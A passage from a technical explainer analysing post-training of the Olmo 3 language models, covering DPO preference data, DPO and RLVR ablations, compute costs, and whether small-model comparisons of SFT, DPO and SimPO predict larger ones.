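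Surprisingly, imitation hurt even though Qwen3 32B scores 12.9 points higher than the model that was learning from it. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen's responses were still weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, but they don't report an experiment that would confirm this. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by one of the developers, suggests that DPO helps the model settle on more stable reasoning strategies, and notes that Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 used a very similar method.

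The developers also tried to update the older approach, in which GPT-4o judged responses from many models. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. The new data was no better than the OLMo 2 preference data and sometimes made the model worse. Nearly all the models writing responses were now so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. The data became useful only after the team included responses from weaker models and always used the worst response as the rejected one. These results agree with Geng and colleagues' earlier findings on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

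This extends the finding to a stronger model and to long reasoning, but it is not an independent confirmation, because Geng, Ivison, Malik and Lambert also worked on Olmo 3.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, more preference pairs didn't always give better results, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset like any other setting. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. They compared nine hand-made mixtures with a nearly uniform random sample and chose the best by experiment. They also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens, because both the AI judge and the larger Qwen model favored long answers.

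### DPO and reinforcement learning, separately and together

The most useful ablation in the Olmo 3 report covers all four combinations of two training stages. Every combination started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model, and reinforcement learning lasted 1,000 steps. The scores are averages over the same ten benchmarks as before.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
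| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it. RLVR adds 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it. Averaged over both orders, DPO contributes 2.4 of the 4.0 points gained and RLVR 1.6. The two stages overlap little, since their separate gains add up to 4.4 points, only 0.4 more than the combined gain.

Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are larger than the evaluation noise. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much each benchmark score varies when they repeat the test. If those errors are independent, the average of ten benchmark scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Variation between training runs would add to this, and nobody measured it here.

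DPO and RLVR also improved different skills. Starting from the SFT model, DPO raised LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points and AIME 2025 by 5.1, but lowered IFEval by 2.0. RLVR raised IFEval by 4.9 and a set of logic puzzles by 5.2. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtakes the DPO model after reinforcement learning, though in their table it finishes 0.5 points ahead on IFEval and 0.2 ahead on the logic puzzles. These differences are too small to matter.

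The comparison can't rank DPO against reinforcement learning as algorithms, because DPO used responses from a much larger model while RLVR used feedback from verifiers and an AI judge. Weaker preference pairs for DPO, or better prompts for RLVR, could reverse the order. To compare the algorithms alone, the developers would have had to train a reward model on the DPO pairs and run PPO or GRPO against it.

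One reason to run DPO first is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If all of a group's responses are correct or all are wrong, their advantages are zero, and the Olmo 3 training code discards the group. With a success rate of $p$ and independent attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

In a hypothetical example, if a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups are useful. If an earlier training stage raises that success rate to 5%, 34% of groups are useful, so reinforcement learning gets about four times as many. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once, even when both had up to 32 attempts.

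DPO doesn't always expand what a model can solve. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to write formal reasoning that software can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved 25 that SFT missed, and SFT solved 8 that DPO missed. DPO more clearly improved how reliably the model solved problems and the quality of its reasoning. The two projects used different tasks and preference data, and either difference could explain why DPO broadened the model's abilities in one project but mostly made them more reliable in the other.

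### From the SFT model to the finished one

The finished Olmo 3 models went through the same stages, in two sizes and two versions. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The math column is the average of four benchmarks, and IFBench tests kinds of instructions not used during development.

| Model | Math | AlpacaEval 2 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 64.9 → 67.6 → 69.1 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |
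| Think 32B | 69.6 → 72.0 → 74.0 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 23.4 → 36.6 → 48.3 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 27.7 → 44.6 → 65.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |

DPO raised math and AlpacaEval scores in all four models, with by far the largest gains in the Instruct versions. Those versions started much lower in math, which left more room for improvement. Reinforcement learning raised math and IFBench scores in all four models but lowered AlpacaEval in three of them, by up to 9.9 points, so a developer who cared mainly about chat might have stopped after DPO.

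The rows describe a sequence of choices and are weaker evidence than the four-way ablation. The 32-billion-parameter models were never trained without DPO, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning alone would have improved them. The developers also selected checkpoints partly by reading responses. For the Instruct models, they ran reinforcement learning on two DPO candidates, one of which had slightly lower benchmark scores but gave better answers in informal tests.

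### What each stage costs

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, testing a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The first round of reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. The team then continued the best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. That continuation used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 100 times as many as the DPO run. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the continuation would cost about $226,000, compared with about $2,300 for the DPO run.

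The extra 21 days produced Olmo 3.1 Think. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Scores were still rising when the developers stopped for lack of computing power. Reinforcement learning used far more computing power than DPO but kept improving the model for much longer. In the Instruct experiments, adding preference pairs eventually stopped helping DPO.

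Generating text uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, as it did in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs. The 32-billion-parameter model needed about five times as much computing power for generation as for training, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 14 times as much. With improved software, the developers repeated their first reinforcement learning run for Think 7B in six days instead of 15, and the model performed about as well. A compute ratio from 2024 may therefore overstate what reinforcement learning requires today, at least for responses of the same length. But responses have become longer, and those of the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training.

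Ettinger and colleagues could not compare all the options for data and algorithms because reinforcement learning was too slow and expensive. They developed the mixture of prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. Many of the settings in the larger model's recipe are therefore guesses based on smaller experiments, even though the finished model performed well.

### Can small experiments predict larger ones?

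Li's comparison of training methods on GSM8K math problems gives a reason to worry about such guesses. Among the methods below, SFT did best and SimPO worst at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion they traded places:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting model* | *31.2* | *75.8* |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

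The larger models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the network's original ones. Li compared LoRA with training the whole network at 3 billion parameters and found hardly any difference, so LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

Much of the reversal between SFT and SimPO may instead come from the format of the answers. GSM8K was scored by exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error. Li reports that with more lenient scoring, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model would gain 3.9 points and the SimPO model would lose 4.9, shrinking SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The two models solved the problems almost equally well, but SimPO was better at formatting answers as the test required.

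The same problem affects Li's ranking of what matters most. It puts model size first, at about 50 points, followed by the type of training at 10, online rather than offline training at 9 and the loss function at 1. But the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 under strict scoring and 62.9 under lenient scoring, so much of the apparent effect of size between 3 and 7 billion parameters also comes from format. The 1-point figure for the loss function doesn't fit the 7-billion-parameter results either, where scores for the four preference losses differ by up to 5.6 points.

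At 7 billion parameters, the methods differed by at most 0.71 points on general benchmarks unrelated to the math training. A developer who chose a loss by GSM8K scores alone could expect little benefit from that choice on other tasks.
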